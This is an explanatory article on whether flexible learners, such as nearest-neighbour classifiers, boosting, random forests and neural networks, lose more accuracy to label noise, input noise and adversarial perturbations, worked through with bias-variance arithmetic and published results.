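# Do more flexible learned models cope worse with noisy data?

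## What the question asks, and the classical argument for a trade-off

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm takes examples, each an input paired with a target, and returns a function that predicts the targets of new inputs. The input might be a photograph and the target the name of the animal in it, or the input might be a patient's record and the target next year's blood pressure. Real data contain errors because people mislabel photographs, cameras blur images, and clerks mistype numbers. According to a long-standing view in statistics, a learner flexible enough to follow fine detail in its training data will also follow these errors, so greater flexibility makes it less robust. The classical argument for this view is short and correct under its assumptions, but it supports a narrower conclusion and covers only one of the things people mean by noise.

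### Three kinds of noise

A linear learner predicts a number from an input x with d components as a weighted sum, w·x, with the weights w chosen to fit its training data. Label noise means wrong or random target values in those data. It affects predictions only through the weights, and the test inputs are clean. The learner is robust to label noise if its weights are almost as good as those it would have learned from correct targets. In classification, where the targets are categories, the noise rate is the fraction of training labels that are wrong, and the usual measure of performance is standard accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

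Input noise is random or natural disturbance of the inputs to a model whose training is finished, such as blur or sensor error. If each component of a linear model's input x picks up an independent error with mean zero and variance τ², the expected squared error of the prediction grows by τ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The effect of input noise depends on how steeply the fitted function rises and falls around the test inputs, and the function can be steep or flat there whether the training labels were accurate or not.

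An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, within a fixed size limit, chosen to make the model err. If its length is limited to r, the worst perturbation points along w and moves the prediction by r‖w‖. A change of the same length in a random direction typically moves the prediction by only r‖w‖/√d, which is a hundredth as much for an image of 100 by 100 grey pixels. Performing well under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well under attack, even if it has been through adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss). Performance under attack is measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under the worst allowed perturbation. In practice, experimenters report accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, which may be higher than the true robust accuracy but can't be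 lower.

Robustness also has to be judged against a baseline. A predictor that always returns the average training target is useless, even though changes in its inputs don't affect it and label noise barely does. Ranking two models by how much performance they lose to noise can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by how well they perform with noise present.

### What flexibility is, and why counting parameters is not enough

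Flexibility, or capacity, is how wide a range of functions a learner can fit. Practitioners can adjust it by changing the number of parameters in a regression or a neural network, the number of neighbours that a nearest-neighbour method averages over (fewer neighbours give more flexibility), the depth of a decision tree, the length of training, or the strength of regularisation. Regularisation is any limit or penalty that keeps a learner from fitting its training data as closely as it could.

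Parameter count is the most familiar measure and an unreliable one. The function a·sin(bx) has two parameters, yet for almost any set of inputs a suitable, very high frequency b brings it as close as one likes to any targets between −a and a. In the other direction, a penalty can leave a model with hundreds of parameters and little freedom to use them. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, a set of lecture notes, use a measure that looks at the fit itself. They hold the n training inputs fixed, suppose that the targets y₁, …, yₙ carry noise of variance σ², and define the degrees of freedom of a fitted function f̂ as

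df = (1/σ²) · Σᵢ Cov(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ)).

Degrees of freedom measure how closely each fitted value moves with its own target, noise included. A learner that always returns the mean of the targets has one degree of freedom, and a learner that reproduces all n training targets has n. Averaging over k nearest neighbours gives n/k. Least squares with p parameters gives exactly p, which is why counting parameters works there. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, gives fewer than p. For example, if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and the penalty shrinks each of 500 weights to a tenth of its least-squares value, the fit has 50 degrees of freedom.

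Degrees of freedom also determine how much the training error understates a model's error on fresh targets drawn at the same inputs. The expected squared error on those targets exceeds the training error by 2σ²·df/n on average. A learner that reproduces its training targets has zero training error and a gap of 2σ². Half of that gap comes from the noise in the fresh targets, and half from the training noise that the learner has copied into its predictions.

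### Bias, variance and irreducible noise

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat set out the classical argument for a trade-off in neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). The review *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) credits them with introducing the idea, but they cite the statistician Ulf Grenander, who wrote of a kind of uncertainty principle in 1951.

Suppose the target at input x is Y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the true average target and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. (Tibshirani and Wasserman point out that this independence is not guaranteed. Mislabelling often violates it, because labelling errors cluster where classes look alike.) A learner takes a random training set and returns f̂. The expected squared error of f̂ at x averages over training sets and over the noise in the new target.

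Write the error as Y − f̂(x) = ε + (f(x) − f̂(x)) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because the noise in the new target has mean zero and is independent of the training data. That leaves σ² + E[(f(x) − f̂(x))²]. Now let f̄(x) be the average prediction over all training sets, and split the remaining difference there: f − f̂ = (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂). Squaring produces another cross term, and it too averages to zero, since f − f̄ is a fixed number and f̄ − f̂ has mean zero by the definition of f̄. The result is

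E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²].

The σ² term is irreducible because even f, the Bayes-optimal predictor for squared error, incurs it. The middle term is the squared bias, the squared difference between f and the learner's prediction averaged over training samples. The last term is the variance, the error from how much the fit changes with the training sample. The squared bias and the variance add up to the excess risk, the learner's expected error above f's.

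Noise therefore adds to the expected error twice, directly as σ² and again through the variance, because the learner fits f̂ to noisy targets. Only the contribution through the variance depends on flexibility.

The equation is an identity that holds for every learner, and it does not force bias and variance to move in opposite directions. They often do, but this is an observation about families of learners. Brady Neal's thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) lists the evidence, which includes cubic splines with a varying smoothing parameter, decision trees of varying size, and polynomials of varying degree. Tibshirani and Wasserman note that a small increase in bias sometimes brings a large drop in variance. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* observes that a model with less of both would be the better model.

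### Least squares, worked through

Least squares shows how much of the noise the fit absorbs. Suppose a learner fits p weights to n examples, with p below n, and X is the n-by-p table of inputs. The fitted values are ŷ = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. If the noise in the targets is independent with variance σ², the fitted values have covariance matrix σ²H. The diagonal entries of H add up to p, so the average variance at the training inputs is σ²p/n. *Some notes on bias-variance trade-off* (University of Toronto, 2010) gives the same result as an average prediction error of σ²(1 + p/n), which also includes the noise in the new target.

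With n = 1,000 and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.01 for p = 10 and 0.5 for p = 500. Each further parameter adds σ²/n, or 0.001, so it is worth including only if it lowers the average squared bias by more than that. If σ² rises to 4, the threshold rises to 0.004, fewer parameters meet it, and the best p falls. More data lower the threshold, so 4,000 examples with noise variance 4 give the same threshold as 1,000 examples with noise variance 1.

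Suppose, for example, that the average squared bias with p parameters is 10/p. The excess risk at the training inputs is then 10/p + σ²p/1,000.

| Parameters | No noise | σ² = 1 | σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 2.02 |

### Three versions of the claim

The classical claim is that the best level of flexibility falls as noise rises, if the true function and the amount of data stay the same. In the table, the best of the four fits has 500 parameters without noise, 100 at σ² = 1 and 50 at σ² = 4.

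People easily move from that claim about where an optimum lies to a stronger one. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), by Neal and colleagues, collects some examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff wrote in 2002 that the need for a trade-off "has long been known", and added in a footnote that they deliberately gave no precise definition of bias or variance. In a widely read 2012 explainer, Fortmann-Roe tied the trade-off to parameter count, writing that as parameters are added, bias steadily falls and variance becomes the main concern.

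For every pair of rows in the table, the more flexible model loses more to noise, since σ²p/n grows with p. With regularisation, a more flexible model can lose less. The ridge fit with 500 weights, each shrunk to a tenth of its least-squares value, has a variance at σ² = 1 of a hundredth of 0.5, or 0.005. This is half the variance of the unpenalised fit with 10 weights, although the ridge fit has five times as many degrees of freedom. Shrinking the weights also introduces bias, which would be present with or without noise.

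Another claim is that flexible models end up with higher total error. At σ² = 1, noise adds 0.5 to the excess risk of the fit with 500 parameters and 0.01 to that of the fit with 10, but the larger fit still has about half the excess risk, 0.52 against 1.01. It becomes the worse of the two only when σ² exceeds 2. Which model ends up worse depends on the noise level, the amount of data, and the rigid model's bias. The classical claim that noise adds more error to flexible models can therefore hold even if the flexible model has lower total error at every noise level found in practice.

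### The early experiments

Many demonstrations of the trade-off vary flexibility but not noise. *Trade-offs in model flexibility*, a teaching notebook, fits decision trees of increasing depth to the records of about 39,000 patients, roughly 4% of whom had sepsis. It scores them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On held-out patients, the AUC rises from 0.560 at depth 1 to 0.651 at depth 4, then falls to 0.509 when depth is unlimited and the tree separates its training patients perfectly. This is good evidence that a best depth exists, but not that noise changes it, because the noise is the same throughout. The notebook does vary the amount of data, and a depth-4 tree trained on only 200 patients scores 0.473.

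Geman and colleagues did vary the noise. They scattered points over a rectangle crossed by a sine curve and took 50 training examples from above the curve and 50 from below. In the clean version, each label depended only on which side of the curve the point was on. In the noisy version, they moved each point to a random spot within unit distance, labelled it by the side where it landed, and gave the learner its original position. This produced label noise concentrated near the curve. They repeated the training on 100 independent training sets, which let them compute bias and variance directly. For nearest neighbours, the best number of neighbours rose from two or three on the clean task to eight or nine on the noisy one. For neural networks with one hidden layer, the best number of hidden units fell from 15 to one.

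Both shifts go in the direction the classical claim predicts, so the experiment is still a clean illustration of it. But the fall from 15 units to one probably overstates the effect of noise alone. Moving the points before labelling them also blurs the true average target, so that it changes gradually across the sine curve instead of jumping, and a smoother target requires less flexibility regardless of variance. The single-unit network also did best on squared error, and it might not have done best on standard accuracy, because it can produce only a straight boundary, while the best possible classifier on the noisy task still follows the original sine curve almost exactly.

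Their results on handwritten digits were less clear. They took 1,200 digits from 12 writers and flipped each pixel with probability 0.2, in both training and test images, leaving the labels correct. Nearest neighbours and a related kernel method again gave the expected trade-off curves. A network with four hidden units did best after about 100 training steps, then got worse on test digits while its fit to the training digits kept improving, so training time behaved like other measures of flexibility. But when they increased the number of hidden units to 24, choosing the best stopping time for each size, the variance dipped in the largest networks. Geman and colleagues attributed the dip to incomplete convergence and early stopping, and kept their general claim. Neal's thesis treats the same dip as "the first glimpse" of problems with that claim. The largest size had only 10 training runs,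 against 50 for the others, which was too few to settle the question.

### The assumptions that later work dropped

Geman and colleagues concluded from the dilemma that learning to recognise objects in real scenes from examples alone was infeasible in practice, because controlling the variance would take too many examples. Neural networks with more parameters than training examples have since become very good at recognising objects, which led researchers to re-examine the conditions under which the σ²p/n argument holds.

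The formula applies only when there are fewer parameters than examples. At p = n, least squares interpolates, meaning it fits every training example exactly, including any wrong labels. Past that point XᵀX has no inverse, and infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. The formula also understates the variance at new inputs, because it averages over the training inputs. For new inputs drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the average variance is σ²p/(n − p − 1). With p = 500 and n = 1,000, that is about 1.0σ² instead of 0.5σ², and it grows without limit as p approaches n. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023), which re-examines parameter counting, describes the conventional picture as a U-shaped curve of error against complexity. It describes the challenge to that picture as double descent, a second fall in test error once p exceeds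 n, which appears in linear regression as well as in neural networks.

The argument also assumes no regularisation. Geman and colleagues already suspected that stopping training early might reduce the variance of an oversized network. If a practitioner retunes a penalty as the noise rises, the classical claim still implies that noisier data call for a stronger penalty, but no longer that the model should have fewer parameters.

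Finally, the decomposition includes noise only in the targets. Its variance term measures how much f̂(x) changes when the training set changes, whereas input noise and adversarial perturbations test how much f̂(x) changes when x changes. A function chosen before seeing any data has zero variance, but its output can still change sharply between neighbouring inputs. The argument needs a further premise to show that flexible models are more sensitive to disturbed inputs, for instance that a function passing through noisy targets at nearby inputs has to be steep between them.

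## Nearest neighbours, boosting and forests trained on wrong labels, 1967 to 2024

In least squares, every training target affects every weight, so one wrong target shifts predictions everywhere. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by a majority vote of the labels of the k closest training inputs, so a wrong label can change predictions only nearby. A small k makes the classifier more flexible but leaves few correct labels to outvote a wrong one.

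### Counting the votes

Suppose the true label is constant around a new input and a random 20% of the training labels there are wrong. The prediction is wrong if more than half of the k neighbours have wrong labels. For k = 1, the probability is 20%. For k = 5, at least three labels must be wrong, which has probability 10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵, or 5.8%. For k = 15, at least eight must be wrong, which has probability of about 0.4%. A classifier trained on labels that are 80% correct can therefore be more than 99% correct. At a noise rate of 40%, the same three classifiers are wrong on 40%, 32% and 21% of inputs, and reducing the error to 2% takes about 100 neighbours.

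A large k causes more errors near a class boundary. A test input just inside a straight boundary may have only eight of its 15 nearest neighbours on its own side. The other seven belong to the other class, and most of them vote for that class. Test inputs in an isolated group of five training points are misclassified even more often, because ten of the 15 votes come from outside the group. The table gives the error on clean test labels when 20% of training labels are wrong. It assumes that an input near the boundary has a bare majority of its neighbours on its own side, including the closest one.

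| Position of the test input | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep inside one class | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Just inside a straight boundary | 20% | 35% | 42% |
| In an isolated group of five training points | 20% | 5.8% | 84% |

In the bias-variance decomposition, raising k lowers variance and adds bias. The best k depends on how many test inputs fall in each row. More noise raises the best k, as the classical claim predicts. More training data bring the 15 nearest neighbours closer, which moves test inputs from the lower rows into the top one.

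### What more data can repair

In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out what happens for k = 1 as the training set grows without limit. The nearest neighbour then lies so close to the test input that both have practically the same probability η of belonging to the positive class. Their labels are independent draws, which disagree with probability 2η(1 − η). The Bayes-optimal predictor errs there with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η, so the nearest-neighbour error is 2r(1 − r). Averaging over inputs gives the bound stated in *Convergence of the nearest neighbor rule* (1971): if R* is the Bayes-optimal error, the limiting error R satisfies

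R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

This bound is often quoted as "at most twice the optimal error". It counts errors against test labels as noisy as the training labels. If the true labels are certain and noise flips 20% of the labels in both sets, R* is 20% and R is 32%. The nearest-neighbour error against clean test labels is 20%, as in the table.

Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, measured error on test labels free of the added noise, and allowed larger k. Let τ₊ be the probability that noise flips a positive label and τ₋ the probability that it flips a negative one. The probability that the recorded label at x is positive is then

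η̂(x) = (1 − τ₊ − τ₋)·η(x) + τ₋.

If both rates equal τ, this becomes η̂ − ½ = (1 − 2τ)(η − ½). As long as τ is below one half, the noise shrinks the majority at each input but never reverses it, so a large enough vote still finds the right class. For k of at least 8, Gao and colleagues bound the expected error by

R* + 2R*/√k + 2τ/((1 − 2τ)√k) + 5·max(L, √L)·√d·(k/n)^(1/(1+d)).

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input dimensions, and L is the Lipschitz constant of η, the most that η can change per unit of distance. The third term, the only one that contains the noise rate, is 0.67/√k at τ = 0.2 and 4/√k at τ = 0.4, so the higher rate requires 36 times as many neighbours for the same guarantee. The last term bounds the harm from neighbours that are too far away. In 20 dimensions, halving it at a fixed k takes about two million times as much data, so the guarantee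 is of little use there unless the data have some simpler structure.

If k grows with n while k/n shrinks to zero, every term except R* vanishes. The averaging behind the vote has n/k degrees of freedom, which then grow without limit. With k = √n, for example, they rise from 100 at n = 10,000 to 1,000 at n = 1,000,000, and the number of votes behind each prediction also rises from 100 to 1,000. The classifier becomes both more flexible and less sensitive to wrong labels, so flexibility alone does not make a classifier sensitive to label noise. This is consistent with the classical claim, which holds the amount of data fixed.

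The nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 does not recover in this way. Gao and colleagues prove that, under symmetric noise at rate τ, its error as the data grows lies between R* + (1 − 2R*)τ and 2R* + (1 − 4R*)τ, where R* is the Bayes error. When R* is zero, both bounds equal τ, so the error converges to the noise rate.

Unequal flip rates cause a different problem. Suppose noise flips 40% of positive labels and no negative ones. Then η̂ = 0.6η, which exceeds one half only where η exceeds 0.83. Inputs with η between 0.5 and 0.83 should get a positive label, but most of the recorded labels around them are negative, and neither a larger k nor more data will help. The share of inputs affected depends on the distribution, though Gao and colleagues describe them as "a handful of examples". If noise flips 60% of positives and 10% of negatives, which their assumptions allow, even inputs that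 are certainly positive have η̂ = 0.4, and the vote gets all of them wrong. Gao and colleagues propose estimating the two rates and moving the voting threshold to match. They prove that this restores convergence to R* when the rates are known.

### Why AdaBoost concentrates on wrong labels

Boosting builds an accurate classifier by adding up many weak ones. The best-known version is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s. It starts with equal weights on all training examples. In each round it fits a base classifier, such as a small decision tree, to the weighted data and computes the weighted error err. It gives that classifier a vote of a = ½·log((1 − err)/err). It then multiplies the weights of the misclassified examples by eᵃ and those of the others by e⁻ᵃ, so the mistakes count for more in the next round. The final classifier is the sign of the total vote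 F(x).

When a base classifier has a weighted error of 20%, each mistake doubles an example's weight and each correct prediction halves it. After five such classifiers, an example that all of them got wrong has 1,024 times the weight of one that all of them got right. The extra weight is useful if the example is hard, but harmful if its label is wrong, because good base classifiers will keep predicting a different label.

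With labels y of +1 or −1, the margin m = y·F(x) is positive when the vote agrees with the label, and AdaBoost gives each example a weight of exp(−m). *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) explains the problem through potential functions, which are smooth functions that a booster minimises in place of the error count. AdaBoost minimises the average of exp(−m). A variant called LogitBoost minimises the average of ln(1 + exp(−m)), which caps each weight at 1. If a correctly labelled example has a margin of 5 and a mislabelled copy has a margin of −5, AdaBoost gives the mislabelled copy about 22,000 times as much weight, and LogitBoost about 148 times as much. Both still give a mislabelled example more weight as the vote for its correct label gets stronger.

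### Four examples that defeat a convex booster

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that no convex potential solves the problem if it has a continuous derivative, never rises with the margin, has a negative slope at zero and approaches zero at large margins. They use two base classifiers that return the input's coordinates, x₁ and x₂, so the booster learns a score α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. The training set has four examples, all labelled positive, and depends on a small number γ.

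| Example | Copies | Input (x₁, x₂) | Score at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1 | (1, 0) | 2.92 |
| Puller | 1 | (γ, 5γ) | 1.03 |
| Penaliser | 2 | (γ, −γ) | −0.03 |

Without noise, any positive α₁ with α₂ = 0 classifies all four examples correctly. The last column shows the result for LogitBoost's potential with γ = 0.05 and a noise rate of 10%. The average potential is then lowest at about α₁ = 2.92 and α₂ = 3.54, where both penalisers have negative scores, so the classifier gets half of the clean examples wrong.

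Noise gives the large-margin example a negative label 10% of the time, which makes its margin −α₁. The high potential at that margin keeps α₁ from growing much beyond 3. An α₁ of 3 adds only about 0.15 to the scores of the other three examples, far below the score of ln 9, or about 2.2, that would minimise the potential at any single input. Raising α₂ adds 5γ to the puller's score for every γ it takes from each penaliser's. This lowers the puller's potential by more than it raises the penalisers', so the total potential keeps falling until the penalisers are misclassified.

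Long and Servedio prove that for every noise rate between zero and one half, and every potential of this kind, some γ produces the same failure. The dataset may depend on the noise rate and the potential, so the theorem does not imply that boosting fails on typical data. Long and Servedio also prove matching results for two forms of regularisation. The failure can still occur when boosting stops after any number of rounds chosen in advance. When the total size of the voting weights is limited in advance, the error can come arbitrarily close to one half.

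They also ran three boosters for 100 rounds on a related problem with binary features and 10% label noise. Average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, a variant with a gentler potential. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) measured error on clean test labels in a version of that problem with an adjustable margin. Without noise, every booster it tested had 0% error. With 10% noise and the narrowest margin, error was 23% for AdaBoost and 22% for the paper's version of LogitBoost. With a wider margin, error was 2% and 0%, so the harm from noise depends heavily on how narrowly the classes are separated.

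### Whether the loss or the model class is at fault

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) attributes the failure to the linear model, whereas most readers of the theorem had concluded that convex losses cannot tolerate label noise. On clean data, the linear model only needs to give every example the right sign, which it can do. With 10% noise, the potential is lowest when every example scores exactly ln 9, and two weights cannot give these three different inputs the same score. Long and Servedio had noted in 2010 that a learner free to choose any function could keep the penalty for every error equally small by classifying every example with the same low confidence.

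Mansour and colleagues built ModaBoost, a booster that follows the same scheme as those in the theorem and can use the same losses, but can produce several kinds of model. It fails on Long and Servedio's data when it produces linear models, as the theorem predicts. With decision trees or nearest-neighbour models, it recovers the Bayes-optimal prediction at any noise rate below one half, provided the loss treats the two classes symmetrically. The tree needs only one round because the correct prediction is the same at every input. In small experiments with four losses, trees and one-nearest-neighbour models always reached the Bayes-optimal prediction, while linear models fell to chance accuracy once γ was small enough.

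The tree succeeds so quickly partly because all four labels are positive, which means that a linear model with an added constant would also solve the problem at once. Adding a mirror image of each example, at −x with a negative label, removes that shortcut without changing the original linear problem, and a tree then needs only one split. So label noise defeats the rigid learner here but doesn't harm the more flexible one, the reverse of the least-squares case.

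Mansour and colleagues say that their analysis does not address generalisation. They train on the whole domain, with each input appearing many times and mislabelled at exactly the noise rate. At 10% noise, every input has nine correct labels for each wrong one. ModaBoost counts tied neighbours together, so its "one nearest neighbour" uses all of these labels. Most real datasets contain each input only once, and Gao and colleagues proved that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier then copies the noise. Mansour and colleagues therefore show that flexible models can represent the right answer under noise, but leave open whether such models will find it from a finite sample.

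Changing the loss also works. Freund's BrownBoost uses a non-convex potential that gives little weight to examples with very negative margins, in effect abandoning them. Cheamanunkul and colleagues tested it on the narrow-margin problem with the same linear model. Its error on clean labels was 0% at 10% noise and 9% at 30% noise, compared with 24% for AdaBoost at 30% noise. Mansour and colleagues themselves warn against blaming the model class alone. The failure requires both a convex potential and a rigid model, and replacing either can prevent it.

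Robustness to noise is easy to achieve with a loss that learns badly. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) examined the loss 1 − m, which other researchers had proved immune to symmetric label noise for linear models of limited size. On a small dataset that a line separates perfectly, minimising this loss produces a classifier that gets half of the distribution wrong even when every label is correct, which is already as bad as guessing, so noise does not make it worse.

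### How forests fit wrong labels without spreading them

Linear rigidity can't fully explain AdaBoost's trouble with noise, because the earlier evidence that Long and Servedio cite includes a 2000 comparison by Thomas Dietterich that used ensembles of decision trees. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, nevertheless argue that boosted trees resist noise well if the trees are deep and the boosting continues for many rounds. They compare AdaBoost with random forests, which grow each tree on a random resample of the training data, consider only a random subset of the features at each split, and take a majority vote of the trees. Both methods usually interpolate when the trees are fully grown.

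Wyner and colleagues argue that a deep tree can isolate a mislabelled example in a small region, so that the error does not spread to its neighbours. This region differs from tree to tree, so when the trees vote, only a small area around the example stays wrong. They call the result "spiked-smooth". They illustrate it with 20 training points spread over a square, where every input should get a positive label but five points have negative ones. If each wrong label affects only its own cell of a 20-by-20 grid, an interpolating classifier is wrong on 5 of 400 cells, or 1.25% of the square. If the trees may split on only one of the two features, the classifier is simpler, but each wrong label affects a full strip and the classifier is wrong on 25% of the square.

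In a simulation of the same kind, they trained three classifiers on 400 points, 80 of them with wrong labels. One nearest neighbour labelled 79% of the square correctly, close to the 80% expected. AdaBoost with trees up to eight levels deep got 87% right after 100 rounds, and a forest of 500 trees got 94%. All three fitted the training data perfectly, so they differed only in how much of the surrounding area each wrong label affected.

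Wyner and colleagues repeated this in 20 dimensions with 5,000 training points, 1,000 of them mislabelled. AdaBoost's error on 10,000 random test points peaked at 14.3% after nine rounds, then fell to 1.75% after 100 rounds and 0.08% after 1,000. The forest misclassified one test point. These figures understate the effect of the wrong labels, because random points in 20 dimensions are almost never close to a training point. They therefore also tested points only 0.1 away from the mislabelled examples. The one-nearest-neighbour classifier got all of these wrong. AdaBoost's error was much higher there than on random points, but it kept falling as boosting continued.

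To explain the improvement, they split the 1,000 rounds into ten blocks of 100. Each block alone fitted all the training labels, so the full run was a weighted average of ten interpolating classifiers. In a smaller example with 400 training points, 20% label noise and a diagonal class boundary, blocks of ten rounds also made different mistakes. The average correlation between the errors of two blocks was 0.49, compared with 0.81 for groups of trees from a forest and 0.92 for groups of trees trained only on random resamples. Over 200 repetitions, disagreement with the Bayes-optimal predictor fell from 19% after ten rounds to 15% after 100.

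They use the same example to test rigid base classifiers. Standard advice would favour stumps, which are trees with a single split, because the true boundary here depends on the sum of two features. After 250 rounds, boosted stumps disagreed with the Bayes-optimal predictor on 14.1% of test points and boosted deep trees on 11.6%, although the stumps had not fitted all the training labels. The stumps began to get worse after about 25 rounds, so these figures do not show how deep trees compare with stumps stopped at their best.

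A learner that always predicted the majority class would have been perfect in the simulations with a constant true label. In another simulation, the label depended on whether a point lay inside a circle, and noise flipped 10% of labels, so no classifier could get below 10% error. AdaBoost and the forest had about 13% error, a pruned decision tree 18%, and one nearest neighbour 20%. The pruned tree did badly because it could draw only a crude rectangle around the circle. It would have had this bias even without noise, so the comparison shows that the flexible ensembles were better overall, but not that noise hurt them less.

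Wyner and colleagues measured the loss on real data. They trained on 70% of 5,404 recordings of vowels, then flipped 100 of the training labels and trained again. Error on the test recordings rose from 9.0% to 10.2% for AdaBoost, from 9.4% to 10.0% for the forest, and from 10.5% to 12.6% for one nearest neighbour. The last rise is almost exactly what one would expect if each flipped label reversed the predictions in its own neighbourhood. They also flipped 5% of the labels in five standard datasets, which increased test error by the following amounts, in percentage points.

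| Dataset | One nearest neighbour | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting records | 2.71 | 0.30 | 1.63 |
| Breast cancer | 2.29 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 1.75 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Haberman (cancer survival) | 1.55 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| German credit | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

Label noise reduced the ensembles' accuracy less than that of the one-nearest-neighbour classifier in nine of the ten comparisons, and by the same amount in the tenth. This is good evidence that two interpolating methods can differ greatly in their sensitivity to noise, so fitting the wrong labels does not by itself determine how much harm they do. The comparison included no rigid model, so it is not evidence that flexible models are more robust than rigid ones. The increase in error on the Haberman data was small, but the error was 34%, and a classifier that inaccurate has less accuracy to lose.

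### Whether noise makes simple models good enough

Flexible models may gain little from their flexibility when data are very noisy, even if they can tolerate the noise. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* for tables of data about people, such as credit and criminal records. They study the Rashomon set, the set of all models in a given class whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The Rashomon ratio is that set's share of the whole class. When the ratio is large, good models are common, so at least one of them is more likely to be simple enough for a person to read.

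Semenova and colleagues argue that noisy data leads analysts to choose simpler models. Random label flips raise the variance of a classifier's loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of clean labels, flipping 20% of the labels at random makes it wrong on 26%, and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The researchers prove that the variance rises under random flips, flips whose probability depends on the input, and a kind of noise concentrated near the class boundary. They then bound the gap between training error and true error by a formula containing √(2σ²/n), where σ² is the largest loss variance among the good models and n is the number of training examples. More noise therefore allows a larger gap. An analyst who sees the gap through cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the training data, will respond by choosing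 a simpler class of models, in which a larger share of the models are good.

They tested the analyst's step on four datasets by adding up to 25% label noise and letting cross-validation choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise rose, and so did the chosen number of trees for gradient boosting, a relative of AdaBoost. These experiments do vary the noise, and they confirm the classical claim. The result is consistent with the success of deep trees in forests, because a forest reduces its trees' errors by voting, while a single tree relies mainly on limited depth. For the last step, they found larger Rashomon ratios in simpler classes across 19 datasets, and proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions about the data.

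The theory is less conclusive than the experiments. The error bound is an upper limit, so a higher bound does not prove that the actual gap grows. Nobody can compute the bound in practice, because it depends on the unknown distribution. The Rashomon ratio can rise just because the class has lost many bad models, without any simple model becoming more accurate. Semenova and colleagues offer another argument, which does not depend on the analyst. As label noise rises, the good models within a fixed class tend to disagree more with one another, which suggests that the set of good models is becoming more varied and might include simple ones.

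In *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that label noise has the same effect as a larger penalty on complexity. If noise flips each label with probability ρ, a classifier with error e on clean labels has error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e on noisy ones. Suppose a learner minimises error plus λ times some measure of complexity. Subtracting ρ from this total and dividing by 1 − 2ρ does not change which model is best, so learning from noisy labels with penalty λ gives the same result as learning from clean labels with penalty λ/(1 − 2ρ). If the penalty for a tree is 0.01 per leaf, an extra leaf on clean data must lower the error by more than 1 percentage point. At 20% noise it must lower the clean error by more than 1.7 points, and at 40% noise by more than 5.

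The result holds for any class of models, but only if the learner minimises the error count itself, averaged over the possible noise outcomes. AdaBoost and LogitBoost instead minimise convex potentials, and noise can change how these rank models, as it does on Long and Servedio's four examples. The simplification comes entirely from the penalty. With λ = 0, the best model is the same with and without noise, and if an analyst reduces λ as more data arrive, the effect of the noise shrinks.

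By the same formula, a model that performs about as well as another on noisy labels may be less accurate on clean ones. At 40% noise, a difference of 5 percentage points on clean labels shrinks to 1 point on noisy labels. A simple model can then enter the set of good models because noise has narrowed the gap between it and the best model. For outcomes that are inherently random, such as whether a person will be arrested within two years, the hidden difference may have no practical meaning, and Semenova and colleagues mainly have those cases in mind. If the noise comes from clerical errors, however, the simpler model is still 5 points worse at predicting the truth.

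## Test error of larger neural networks trained on wrong labels, 2017 to 2026

A random forest and a one-nearest-neighbour classifier can both fit every wrong label in their training data, yet the forest loses less accuracy. Neural networks can fit wrong labels too, and their flexibility is easy to vary because researchers can widen a network by adding units to each layer without changing anything else. Researchers have trained networks of many widths on the same wrong labels and measured their error on correctly labelled test data. Error usually falls as the networks get wider, but in some settings it rises again at even greater widths.

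### Fitting random labels and learning despite them

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. The networks still reached zero training error, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing because the random labels had no relation to the images. The same networks did well on test images when trained on correct labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomised.

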